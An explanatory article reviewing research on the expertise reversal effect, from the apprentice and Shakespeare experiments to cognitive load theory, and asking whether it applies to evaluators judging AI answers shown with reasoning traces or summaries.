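# The expertise reversal effect and whether it applies to displayed AI reasoning

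## What are the expertise reversal effect and displayed AI reasoning?

In educational psychology, the expertise reversal effect occurs when the better of two instructional formats becomes the worse one as learners gain knowledge of the material. Detailed guidance, such as a problem with its full solution written out, tends to help people who are new to a topic. As they learn more, the same guidance helps less and can eventually hold them back. For example, a class might learn more from full solutions in September, but more from bare problems by December.

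Displayed reasoning is any step-by-step account that a person sees beside an AI system's answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a hard question often gets such an account, and then has to decide whether to believe the answer. The account looks much like a textbook solution, which raises the question of whether findings about textbooks also apply to it.

### Full and partial reversal

Suppose researchers teach a topic to four groups of students and then give everyone the same test. Two groups are new to the topic, and two already know a fair amount about it. In each pair, one group studies with guidance and the other without. The scores in this table are invented.

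| Average test score out of 100 | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60 | 40 |
| Experts | 70 | 85 |

Guidance raises the novices' scores by 20 points and lowers the experts' by 15. If both differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large, the result is a full reversal.

If the guided experts had scored 83 instead of 70, they would trail the unguided experts by only 2 points, which could easily be luck. Guidance would still help the novices by 20 points, so its value would still depend on who gets it. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction and measure it by subtracting one gap from the other. The interaction is 20 − (−15) = 35 points in the original table and 20 − (−2) = 22 points in the altered one. When the interaction is significant but only one of the groups shows a significant difference,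 the result is a partial reversal. This can also happen when guidance makes no clear difference to the novices but clearly hurts the experts.

With the original scores, a teacher who gives everyone the guidance does real harm to the experts. If the 70 were an 83, the guidance would probably waste some of their time and do little else.

Guidance can also help experts less than novices without the effect reversing. If the guided experts in the example had scored 90, guidance would have helped novices by 20 points and experts by 5. The interaction may well be significant, but the guided format is better at both levels. Kalyuga (2007), *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, a much-used review by one of the psychologists who discovered the effect, lists several such results among the true crossovers, so a long list of supporting studies needs to be read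 with some care.

Despite the effect's name, experts usually still outperform novices even in a full reversal, as Kalyuga points out in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, a 2018 article for teachers. In the table, for example, guided experts score 70 and guided novices score 60. Only the ranking of the formats reverses. Guidance "harms" experts in the sense that they learn less than they would have without it, but they don't lose knowledge they already had.

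The "experts" in this literature are usually learners who are further along on a narrow task, not experts in the everyday sense. In his review, Kalyuga uses what he calls a narrow definition, under which an expert is someone who can perform a specific class of tasks fluently, typically skipping some or all of the intermediate steps. By this definition, a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. In one study he reviews, primary school pupils learning to read a bus timetable counted as novices at the start and as relative experts two weeks later. There are exceptions, such as a study of annotated play texts whose experts were highly skilled readers of Shakespeare. Findings about the more typical learners may or may not apply to a physician or an engineer with twenty years of practice.

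### The basics of cognitive load theory

The usual explanation of the effect comes from cognitive load theory, an account of learning based on the limits of human memory. Psychologists began developing the theory in the 1980s and extended it considerably in the 1990s, according to Paas, Renkl and Sweller's *Cognitive Load Theory and Instructional Design*.

Working memory holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. It can handle only a few new items at a time and loses them quickly. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and knowledge already organised there takes up far less working memory when it is used again. Such an organised body of knowledge is called a schema, and it lets a person handle many details as one unit. In an example from Kalyuga, someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 finds 25 × 25 × 4 easy because they can replace 25 × 4 with 100.

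How heavily a task loads working memory depends more on how much a learner must hold in mind at once than on how much there is to learn. This is called element interactivity. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, explain it by contrasting two tasks. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is hard because there are so many of them, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. The written solution to 3x = 9 (3x = 9, 3x/3 = 9/3, x = 3) contains only 15 symbols, but a beginner has to relate all 15 to one another to understand why it works.

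A person with a schema for simple equations takes in the same line at a glance. The number of interacting elements therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. The word "Dog" is three elements for someone still learning the alphabet and one for everyone else. This makes the number of elements hard to measure. Counting symbols is easy, but as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher can only estimate what a learner already knows, from a test or a teacher's judgement.

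Researchers in this tradition then divide the demands on working memory by where they come from. Intrinsic load comes from the inherent difficulty of the material for a learner with a given amount of knowledge. Extraneous load comes from the way someone has presented it. If a diagram and its explanation sit on different pages, the reader has to keep one in mind while hunting for the other, and the hunting teaches nothing about the subject. Both loads draw on the same small supply of working memory, so a badly designed page can use up capacity that the learner needed for understanding. (Older papers count a third kind, germane load, meaning useful effort that a teacher adds on purpose to deepen learning. In newer versions of the theory it has largely disappeared into intrinsic load.)

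The line between intrinsic and extraneous load moves as a learner's knowledge grows, and the expertise reversal effect depends on this shift. An explanation that is essential for a beginner becomes unnecessary reading for someone who already knows its content.

Researchers have most often compared unaided problem solving with the worked example, a problem shown with every step of its solution. Without a worked example, a novice typically compares the problem's current state with the goal and tries moves that might narrow the gap. Given 3x = 9, a novice might subtract 3 from both sides, see that this doesn't help, and try something else, all while remembering the goal. This search can fill working memory and leave little room for learning the method. A worked example makes the search unnecessary. But a learner who already knows to divide by 3 has little search to avoid, and now has printed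 steps to compare with a method that already works. Most cognitive load theorists attribute the harm to that comparison.

### Where the term comes from

The idea developed through experiments that Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller ran in the late 1990s. They trained the same people from novice level upwards and compared teaching formats as the trainees gained skill. In the best known experiment, trainees at first learned most from electrical wiring diagrams with explanations printed inside them, but after enough training they did better with the bare diagrams. In 2003, the three researchers and Paul Ayres named this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

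Educational psychologists had been looking for something like it since the 1960s, when Lee Cronbach began searching for aptitude-treatment interactions, cases where the best way of teaching depends on some characteristic of the student. He defined aptitude very broadly, to include knowledge, skills, learning styles and personality. The search found little that was consistent for most of these, but prior knowledge was the exception. Sigmund Tobias's 1976 review found that structured lessons with plenty of feedback worked better than looser reading material on unfamiliar topics, but that there was no significant difference on familiar ones. This is a partial reversal by the definitions above, although the term wasn't used until 2003.

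Cognitive load researchers mostly added a mechanism to the earlier work on aptitude-treatment interactions. Kalyuga argues that the earlier work stalled because researchers matched teaching methods to students' characteristics without asking what was happening in students' working memory. This is the newer school's account of the older one and should probably be read as such. The methods also changed. Studies of aptitude-treatment interactions usually used students with whatever aptitudes they already had and tested whether the relation between aptitude and results differed between teaching methods. Expertise reversal researchers more often compare distinct groups of novices and experts, or train people during the study to create the expertise. Tobias had recommended such training in 1976.

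### What a user sees beside an AI answer

The AI systems that matter here are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them now produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they give a final answer. This text is the reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. What reaches the user's screen may be the trace or something quite different, and one small question is enough to show the range. A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20 per cent and then takes another 10 per cent off the reduced price. What is the total discount? (It is 28 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.)

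A raw trace is the intermediate text exactly as the model produced it, including false starts. On the coat question, the model might add 20 and 10 to get 30, reject that because the second cut applies to the reduced price, multiply instead, and test the result on a coat costing 100 pounds before settling on 28. Raw traces become very long on harder problems. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied a small reasoning model whose traces on mathematics problems ran to hundreds of steps and sometimes more than a thousand.

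A summary condenses the trace. For the coat, it might read, "The second discount applies to the reduced price, so I multiplied 0.8 by 0.9." Most users of the leading commercial systems see summaries if they see any reasoning at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what appear to be summarised traces, whereas the model DeepSeek R1 gives access to the raw text. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the reasoning they receive from Claude is always a summary, and that one setting omits it.

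A decomposition splits the question into smaller questions and shows the user an answer to each. For a price that is cut twice, the smaller questions are what share of the price remains after the first cut, what share of that remains after the second, and how far the result is below the original price. A reader can check the parts separately, and may be able to judge one part without being able to judge the whole.

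A later justification is an argument that a model writes for an answer that already exists. The argument may be good, but it need not have anything to do with how the answer was produced, and a different model can write it. Palod and colleagues, for example, had DeepSeek V3 write justifications for answers from DeepSeek R1. A user may have no way to tell such a text from a summary of a real trace.

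Even a raw trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Du and colleagues measured how much each step changed a model's chances of reaching its final answer. They found that other language models, given only the text, were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

A trace can also be wrong when the answer is right, so finding a bad step is not quite the same as finding a bad answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. These models are much smaller than commercial systems, and the researchers did not test whether the traces recorded the models' actual computation.

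The evaluator is the person, or sometimes another AI model, who has to judge whether the AI's answer is correct. In one of the simplest versions of this task, Palod and colleagues showed participants a difficult exam question and an AI answer, in most groups with some kind of explanation, and asked them to judge whether the answer was right. In ordinary life, the choice to accept or reject an answer is often less explicit, as when a programmer merges a suggested change or a patient acts on a chatbot's advice.

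Over-reliance is following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. An evaluator can easily avoid one by committing the other, for example by rejecting all advice so as never to follow a wrong answer. Evaluators need discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and how readily they accept answers overall doesn't measure this ability. If displayed reasoning makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, it has made them more trusting but no better at telling the two apart.

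If the expertise reversal effect applies when an AI system shows its reasoning beside an answer that someone must accept or reject, the reasoning should help evaluators who know little about the subject and hinder those who know a lot. One reason to doubt this is that authors and teachers check textbook solutions before students study them, while the steps beside an AI answer may be wrong, and the evaluator may be the first person to read them. A rival prediction is that a fluent but faulty argument will mislead novices, who cannot see the fault, and help experts, who can find it faster with the steps laid out. The question is which prediction is more accurate.

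## How well established is it that guidance helps novices and hurts more knowledgeable learners?

We can use the expertise reversal effect to predict something about AI answers only if it is reliable in ordinary teaching, where the guidance is correct. It is well established that guidance helps novices. Harm to more knowledgeable learners appears in many experiments and in the average across all of them, but many individual results are weak, and very few participants were working professionals.

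### The apprentice experiments

People who know a lot about a subject usually differ from beginners in other ways too. They may be older, quicker or more interested in it, so if guidance helps only the beginners, knowledge may not be the reason. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller largely avoided this problem by giving trade apprentices several weeks of identical training and comparing the formats before and after it. At each stage they tested the apprentices and asked how hard the material had been.

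A 1998 study compared wiring diagrams with and without embedded explanations. Kalyuga's review reports the results as effect sizes, or d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a d of 1 is a difference of 15 points. Beginners did better with the embedded explanations, by 1.67 on a test of operating and troubleshooting the equipment and by 1.89 on a test of finding faults, which are very large differences for educational research. After training, the apprentices did better with the bare diagrams, by 0.44 and 0.88, and also rated them as easier to follow.

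Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (2000) then replaced the printed explanations with spoken ones. Beginners got a diagram with printed text, with narration, with both or with neither. Narration worked better than printed text, but not when the same words also appeared on the screen, and beginners found the diagram alone hardest to understand. After two training sessions, the advantage of narration had disappeared. After another session, apprentices with only the diagram outperformed those who also heard the narration. The theory predicts this gradual shift from advantage to disadvantage, which is probably the most persuasive evidence from these experiments.

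The evidence on worked examples is more mixed. Kalyuga, Tuovinen and colleagues (2001) concluded that inexperienced apprentices learned most from worked examples and that problem solving worked better once they had more experience. But the two halves of this conclusion come from different experiments with different tasks. When apprentices wrote programs for relay circuits, they did much better with worked examples at first, but worked examples had no clear advantage after training. When they wrote switching equations, which they already knew a little about, there was no clear difference at first, and they did better with problem solving later. Neither experiment shows a full reversal on its own. Another 2001 experiment compared worked examples with exploration, in which apprentices designed their own circuits on a screen before writing the equations. This time the order did reverse within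 a single group, but the group had only 17 people.

The table gives Kalyuga's figures for these experiments and a later one on geometry. A positive number means learners did better with the more guided format, and the number of participants is in brackets.

| Comparison | Novices | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded text or bare diagram, troubleshooting (1998) | 1.67 (17) | −0.44 (30) |
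| Embedded text or bare diagram, fault-finding (1998) | 1.89 (17) | −0.88 (30) |
| Narrated or bare diagram (2000) | 1.18 (30) | −0.62 (38) |
| Worked examples or problems, relay programs (2001) | 0.90 (24) | 0.23 (24) |
| Worked examples or problems, switching equations (2001) | −0.26 (24) | −0.75 (24) |
| Worked examples or exploration (2001) | 0.69 (17) | −0.33 (17) |
| Worked examples or problems, geometry (2004) | 1.20 (21) | −0.36 (21) |

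The experiments are small, so only large effects are statistically significant. With 21 people split between two formats, an effect size has to reach about 0.9, and with 38 people about 0.66. By this standard, five of the seven results for novices are significant. For more knowledgeable learners, only the 0.88 on fault-finding is significant, although two of the other six results come close. The check is crude because the original papers used their own tests and Kalyuga's estimates err on the low side where a paper gave too little data. Still, the harm to more knowledgeable learners is clearly less certain than the gain for novices.

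The training design also has weaknesses. The tasks became more complex at each stage so that the apprentices always had something left to learn, which means that the tasks changed along with the apprentices' knowledge. In the first two studies, the later comparison also included more people than the earlier one, probably because the researchers spread the beginners over more formats. In 2000, for example, they started with four formats and ended with two. The two comparisons therefore can't have included exactly the same people.

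### Other ways of finding experts

Most later studies skip the training and sort learners by what they already know. Kalyuga and Sweller did this in 2004 with high school students learning to calculate distances and projections in coordinate geometry. They split the students at the middle score on a short pretest. The less knowledgeable students learned significantly more from worked examples than from solving problems. The interaction was significant, but for the more knowledgeable students Kalyuga reports only a "clear indication" that solving problems was better, so this is a partial reversal.

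Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks in a summary. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, taught 185 engineering students to work out the resistance of electrical circuits. One group saw a worked example before each practice problem, another saw it afterwards, and a third got examples with more and more steps left blank. On test problems that closely resembled the practice ones, the less knowledgeable half averaged 11.52 out of 12 with the example first and 10.76 with the problem first. The more knowledgeable half averaged 11.25 with the example first and 11.84 with the problem first.

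The interaction was significant, and the researchers present it as support for the effect, but nearly everyone scored close to full marks. The follow-up tests also compared the two halves of the class within each format, so they don't show that either half learned more from one format than from another. On test problems with an unfamiliar structure, where much lower scores left room for a difference, the example-first students were slightly ahead in both halves and there was no sign of an interaction. The format with blanks also starts from a complete example, so it should have suited the less knowledgeable students, but they averaged only 10.93 with it.

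Reisslein's doctoral dissertation on the same subject, written a year earlier, has firmer evidence of harm. According to Kalyuga, engineering freshmen who already knew something about circuits did significantly better when they moved quickly or immediately to solving problems than when they moved slowly. Those who knew little did better with the slow transition.

Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The expertise reversal effect*, assigned expertise at random. Their 104 students all reported having no experience with gradient descent, a method of finding the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The students spent about half an hour on the material, and a randomly chosen half became relative experts through extra practice. Within each half, some students watched animations with explanatory text and others watched the animations alone. On tests of remembering the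 material and applying it to something new, novices who had the text scored higher than those who didn't, while experts scored higher without it.

Because participants were randomly assigned to become experts, differences in talent or interest can't easily explain the result, which makes it some of the best evidence that knowledge itself causes the reversal. Rey and Fischer found the same pattern in 2013 with a program that teaches statistical data analysis, as Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017) report in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*. But the experts in these experiments had only just learned the subject. The results suggest that text can get in the way soon after a person has learned what it explains, but we can't infer much from them about people with years of practice.

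### The 2025 meta-analysis

In a 2025 meta-analysis, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with 5,924 participants. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, learners with little prior knowledge did better on average with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support (d = −0.428).

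On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, high support would raise the average novice's score by 7 to 8 points and lower the average expert's by 6 to 7. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would score higher than about 69 per cent of novices with low support, while the average expert with high support would score higher than only about 33 per cent of experts with low support. Educational researchers usually call effects of this size medium.

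The harm to experts is therefore a little smaller than the gain to novices, but the difference is only about one point on such a test and may well be due to chance. The difference was much larger in the older literature. Kalyuga's 2007 table has 48 comparisons with figures for both groups, with medians of about 0.77 for novices and −0.46 for experts. The experts' median is close to the new average, while the novices' is a good deal higher. Part of the reason may be that Kalyuga ordered the two formats so that the novices' result was positive, which raises their median.

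Few of the core experiments establish harm to experts on their own, but the average harm is clear because the results mostly point the same way. In 40 of the 48 comparisons, experts did worse with the format listed in the table as the novices' format. If format made no difference to experts, only about half the results should have gone in that direction. This is good evidence, though weaker than the count suggests, because several comparisons often come from one study and clear reversals are probably easier to publish than null results.

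The effect was larger among older students and strongest in higher education, although there were few studies of primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities than in other subjects.

### Law, medicine and other less structured fields

Most of the experiments above used tasks with a fixed procedure and one right answer, but lawyers and clinicians often face cases with several defensible answers and no agreed way to reach any of them. Montpetit-Tourangeau, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, cite studies of legal and clinical cases in which both novices and advanced learners benefited from worked examples. They suggest this is because such skills take longer to acquire, so an advanced student can still learn from an example.

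Their own experiment involved 61 second-year physiotherapy students learning to choose electrical currents to treat patients with weakness or movement disorders. About half the students in this year typically know little about the task, while the rest are reasonably good at it, often because of earlier jobs or placements. Everyone studied worked examples. Some students then studied a finished concept map, a diagram of how ideas in a subject are related, while others filled in the missing parts of an incomplete one. Filling in a map is the less guided activity, so under the expertise reversal effect it should suit the advanced students better than the novices.

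Both groups solved new problems better after filling in maps. Prior ability changed the activities' effects only on a test of conceptual knowledge. This counts against the rule that novices always need the more guided format. But all the students had worked examples, so the experiment can't show whether the advanced students would have done better without them.

Reversals do occur in less structured subjects. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller describe a 2010 study in which students kept learning journals for a semester, some with prompts to guide their writing. The prompted students did better than the others at first and worse by the end. Experiments with annotated Shakespeare plays also produced a reversal. So knowing whether a field has fixed procedures isn't enough to predict whether the effect will appear.

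The difficulty of the material may matter as much. In a 2006 study that Kalyuga reviews, middle school students used a simulation to learn how the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas are related. Some versions showed only words and numbers, and others added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When the simulation dealt with two of the quantities at a time, the pictures helped students with little knowledge of science and hindered those with more. This difference between the two groups is the largest in Kalyuga's table. When the simulation dealt with all three quantities at once, the pictures helped both groups. More knowledgeable learners may therefore benefit from guidance much as novices do when the material is hard enough.

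Other recent work is mixed. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, analysed the work of 115 university students on six open-ended statistics problems. About half of the students had worked examples, which helped partly because these students wrote better explanations while solving the problems. This part of the benefit was larger for students with less prior knowledge. That fits the idea that guidance loses value as people learn, but it doesn't show that guidance harms more knowledgeable learners. An earlier study that used the same analysis on different students found no benefit of this kind.

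*Rethinking pre-training* (2025) reports that teaching the key concepts before a lesson reduced extraneous load for all learners, including the more knowledgeable ones for whom it should have been redundant. This finding concerns mental effort and doesn't settle whether they learned more. The literature review in *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a study of primary school science, even cites research with results opposite to the expertise reversal effect, in which worked examples were particularly effective for students with more prior knowledge, who were learning to construct mathematical arguments. These students may have found it easier to tell which parts of an example mattered.

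Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller attribute the many partial reversals to small differences in knowledge between a study's novices and experts. In such studies, guidance still helps the experts, but less than it helps the novices. They expect a full reversal to be more likely when the difference is large. The apprentice experiments fit this explanation well, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Whenever guidance fails to harm advanced learners, a defender can reply that they weren't advanced enough. Studies of people who have worked in a field for many years would test that reply, though few exist so far.

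### Predictions for one person or one field

Even where the average effect is reliable, it predicts individual results poorly. With a d of 0.505, a randomly chosen novice with high support will outscore a randomly chosen novice with low support about 64 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean support made no difference. Among experts, the one with less support will outscore the other about 62 per cent of the time. These figures are not quite the chance that guidance will help or harm a particular person, because experiments of this kind can only compare groups. The same person can't learn the material for the first time under both conditions.

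It can also be hard to say who counts as a novice. Researchers often split a class at its middle score, so someone in the upper half of one study might belong in the lower half of another. Seufert's 2003 study of learning from scientific texts and pictures had three levels of prior knowledge. The least knowledgeable students lacked the basic concepts and could not use the help. Kalyuga therefore treats the middle group, which did benefit, as the novices. This reading is reasonable, but it means guidance helps novices only if they know enough to follow it.

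In a university class learning a well-defined technical procedure, detailed guidance is likely to help beginners and hold back students who have already mastered the procedure. This describes the average, so a teacher can better judge what one student needs by watching that student attempt a problem. In law or medicine, guidance will probably become less useful as people gain knowledge, but the evidence is too thin to predict that it will harm experienced practitioners. A job title is also not enough to determine whether someone needs guidance, because an experienced engineer who meets an unfamiliar type of circuit may need the explanation as much as an apprentice does.

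## Why does correct guidance hurt people who already know the material?

A full solution can lower an expert's score, as well as waste their time, even though everything in it is true. Cognitive load theorists think experts use up working memory comparing the guidance with what they already know. Other researchers think guidance bores experts, or spares them some thinking they would have learned from. These explanations could all be partly right, but they have different implications for an expert who is free to ignore the guidance.

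### Reconciling guidance with existing knowledge

Novices use guidance in place of the schemas they lack. According to Kalyuga, people between novice and expert can use their schemas for the familiar parts of a task and guidance for the rest.

An expert who receives full guidance has two sets of directions for the same step, one from the guidance and one from their own knowledge. Even if the two agree, the expert has to work out that they do. For example, someone might solve 3x = 9 by asking what number times three makes nine. If the page shows both sides divided by 3, they have to stop and see that the two methods are equivalent. This step-by-step comparison, called cross-checking, takes up working memory and teaches the expert little or nothing.

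Cognitive load researchers had already described the redundancy effect, in which people learn less when one part of a page repeats another, as when a caption describes a diagram that is clear by itself. In expertise reversal, the page repeats something the reader already knows. Unlike a redundant caption, an editor can't find this repetition just by reading the page, and has to know who the reader is.

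### The Shakespeare experiments

The most direct evidence of cross-checking comes from *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, because Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009) asked experts what they had been thinking. Participants read the 22-line speech in which Othello considers murdering his wife, Desdemona. Some read only the original text, while others also had a modern English version under each line, with the metaphors and classical references explained. Three Shakespeare specialists had checked these notes for accuracy.

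Participants had seven minutes to read the speech at least twice. They then rated its difficulty from 1 (extremely easy) to 9 (extremely difficult) and answered ten questions. Seven questions were about details, such as how Othello describes Desdemona's skin. The other three required understanding the whole speech. For example, participants had to list the signs that Othello loves her.

The novices were 20 Sydney school students in Year 10 who didn't know the play. The experts were 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who had all recently worked with it.

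| Average result | Students with notes | Students without notes | Professionals with notes | Professionals without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on details (out of 10) | 5.50 | 3.20 | 6.00 | 8.36 |
| Questions on the whole speech (out of 12) | 5.40 | 3.40 | 4.91 | 9.55 |
| Rated difficulty (1 to 9) | 3.70 | 5.40 | 6.55 | 1.73 |

The notes had a significant effect on both groups in every row, so this is a full reversal. Notes also helped another 20 students with a speech from *Romeo and Juliet*, but no experts took part in that experiment.

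After the test, the researchers asked the professionals what they had been thinking as they read. Of the 11 with notes, seven said they had compared the notes with their own understanding of the lines, and seven said the notes had interrupted them or broken the flow. One said they asked themselves at each line whether they would have interpreted it that way, and were still thinking about this when the next line began. The professionals without notes talked about imagery, Othello's intentions and performances they had seen. Only one professional found the notes helpful. He said they drew his attention to something in the scene he had never considered.

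Cross-checking distracts someone trying to understand a speech, although it is much of the job of judging an AI answer. The interviews make it a plausible cause of the lower scores but don't prove it. Oksa and colleagues don't report whether the seven professionals who mentioned it scored lower than the other four. The professionals also described their thoughts after a test that some of them probably found uncomfortable. The difficulty ratings are better evidence in this respect, because participants gave them before seeing the questions.

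The effect is suspiciously large. On the questions about the whole speech, the professionals with notes scored 4.64 points lower than the other professionals, a d of about 2.9, which is nearly seven times the average harm to experts in the 2025 meta-analysis. Chance differences between small groups can't easily explain this, since a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from 1.7 to 4.1. It is more likely that something about this experiment was unusually hard on experts.

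One possible reason is the layout. The researchers wanted students to read both texts, so they made the notes hard to tell apart from the verse. Professionals would have recognised Shakespeare's lines, but they still had to pick them out from between the notes, and they had roughly twice as much to read in the same seven minutes.

The content of the notes may have mattered as well. Scholarly editions give several meanings for many of the speech's allusions, and the researchers chose one for each. Two professionals said the notes conflicted with their own reading, and two found them too restrictive. Some of the harm may therefore come from disagreeing with a defensible but narrow interpretation, rather than from reading something one already knows. Such disagreement is less likely with the wiring diagrams in the apprentice experiments, because people who understand a circuit usually agree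 on how it works.

Even so, the professionals with notes did no better on the whole speech than students who had never studied the play, which is odd. One of these professionals probably knew the speech by heart. Such experts should be able to name some signs of Othello's love from memory, however distracting the page is. Perhaps some were annoyed and put less effort into their answers, or answered from the simplified notes instead of their own knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that intrusive, simplified notes can hurt experts, but cross-checking probably isn't the only reason.

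### Learning by filling the gaps

Guidance might also hurt experts by making things too easy for them. The psychologist Danielle McNamara and her colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s through experiments on coherence, the extent to which a text spells out how its ideas are connected. "The valve failed. Blood flowed backwards" is less coherent than "Because the valve failed, blood flowed backwards". A reader who doesn't understand hearts may see the first version as two separate facts, but one who does can supply the missing link, and in doing so connects the text with other things they know.

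In a 1996 experiment, readers who knew little about the subject did better on problem-solving and inference questions after reading a science text with added explanations, while knowledgeable readers did better after a sparser version. The researchers concluded that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say" (quoted in Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing*, 2022). But Kalyuga notes that both groups did better with the fuller version on questions that covered only what the text had said.

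McNamara explains this pattern by proposing that readers build both a record of the text's explicit ideas and a model of the situation the text describes, which combines those ideas with what they already knew. Added explanations make the record easier to build, while gaps in the text force knowledgeable readers to work on the model.

If McNamara is right, experts learn less from a guided text because they find it easy, whereas cognitive load theorists expect them to find it harder than an unguided one. Difficulty ratings can help distinguish these explanations, and where researchers collected them, experts mostly rated the version without guidance as easier. Kalyuga suggests on these grounds that McNamara's result may be another case of the expertise reversal effect as he explains it. The ratings support his explanation of his own experiments, but they come from different people reading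 different materials, so they can't show why McNamara's expert readers learned less from the guided text.

The Shakespeare results also fit the load account better. The professionals with notes lost points even on simple questions about details. If the text had merely been too easy for them, it should have helped them answer those questions.

Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, found three patterns in the McNamara group's own results on deeper understanding: sometimes coherence made no difference, sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text while other readers were unaffected, and sometimes the result fully reversed. Long and colleagues' own experiments, which used summaries of *Star Trek* episodes, gave the idea some indirect support. Knowledge and coherence interacted in their effect on whether readers vividly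 recollected a sentence, but not on whether it seemed familiar.

Later findings are mixed. Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, found that the quality of readers' self-explanations correlated more strongly with their comprehension when the text left more gaps. This correlation fits the idea that gaps prompt useful thinking, but doesn't prove it. One of McNamara's later studies found that coherent texts can be better for knowledgeable readers who also read strategically, perhaps because they make the connections whether or not the text forces them to.

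In the largest test, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) gave 511 high school students a reading test on ecosystems or women's suffrage, with texts that were either high or low in coherence. Average scores with the high- and low-coherence texts were 15.21 and 14.95 out of 33 on ecosystems, and 11.19 and 11.36 on suffrage. Students who knew more about the topic did better, but their knowledge did not change the effect of coherence on either test, which is evidence against the idea that coherent texts hurt knowledgeable readers.

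The researchers, who included McNamara, say they failed to replicate the earlier findings. They suggest that their edits may not have affected the passages the questions were about, or that the test's built-in support may have hidden a difference. Either is possible, but if the first explanation is right, writers can't count on the benefit, because it depends on which sentences they edit.

### Boredom and frustration

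Experts may also learn less from detailed guidance because they stop trying. In *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, a review of research on effort and motivation, Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues (2014) say that more experienced learners may find worked examples dull and unchallenging. Failing at a problem can change this by giving them a reason to look up the step they missed.

Boredom and cognitive load can also reinforce each other. Kalyuga accepts that unnecessary load may discourage learners and so make the reversal stronger. Several of the Shakespeare professionals called the notes frustrating, which could equally describe a motivational problem or a strained working memory.

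Rey and Buchwald tested the two explanations against each other in their experiment with randomly assigned experts, and found that differences in cognitive load explained the reversal better than differences in overall motivation. However, one part of their motivation measure, how likely students thought they were to succeed, partly overlapped with a measure of load, which makes sense because people who find something hard also tend to expect to do badly at it. The experts in this experiment were also newly trained. An actor who has performed a play for years might react more strongly to being told what it means than these experts did to their extra text.

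### Counting interacting elements

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller restate the cognitive load account in terms of element interactivity, the number of things a learner has to relate to one another at once. A worked example removes most of the elements a novice would have to handle while searching for a method. An expert already recalls the whole method as a single element, so the example removes almost nothing and adds more elements, because the expert has to compare its steps with the method they know.

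In this version of the theory, gaining expertise has much the same effect as being given simpler material. The three researchers tested this in 2015 by teaching geometry. Novices learned to solve problems better from worked examples, but they learned simple formulas better by producing the answers themselves than by reading them. More knowledgeable students did better without the answers on both tasks, which suggests that the problems had become as simple for them as the formulas were for novices.

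This explains why guidance stops helping people as they learn, but not quite why it starts to hurt them. In one of the apprentice experiments, when the material was simple, the results did not differ significantly between people who studied worked examples and people who explored for themselves. If expertise only made material simpler, guidance should be useless to experts but harmless. For guidance to do harm, either cross-checking must add load or doing the work oneself must have some value. The result with the formulas seems to fit the second explanation better, because even novices learned more by producing the formulas, and they had no method of their own to compare with the answers.

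The load and active-processing accounts may be more compatible than they seem. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, suggest that cognitive load theory can explain many cases where making learners do more of the work doesn't help. Producing an answer is good practice for people with working memory to spare, which experts usually have when facing a complicated problem and novices don't.

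Counting elements is also least reliable where the reversal most depends on it. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller acknowledge that some mental processes are hard to describe as a definite number of elements, such as connecting new information with prior knowledge and blocking out what is irrelevant. Experts do more or less the same things when they cross-check.

### The dispute over measuring load

Most of the evidence about load comes from asking people how hard something was. The Shakespeare experiments used a single rating from 1 to 9. Oksa and colleagues defend such ratings because they correlate highly with more direct measures. But Kuldas and colleagues point out that perceived difficulty can reflect motivation as well as load. An expert who rates an annotated speech 7 may mean that it strained their memory or that it irritated them. Martin's literature review contrasts the theory's success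 over 40 years with the attempts to measure load directly and objectively.

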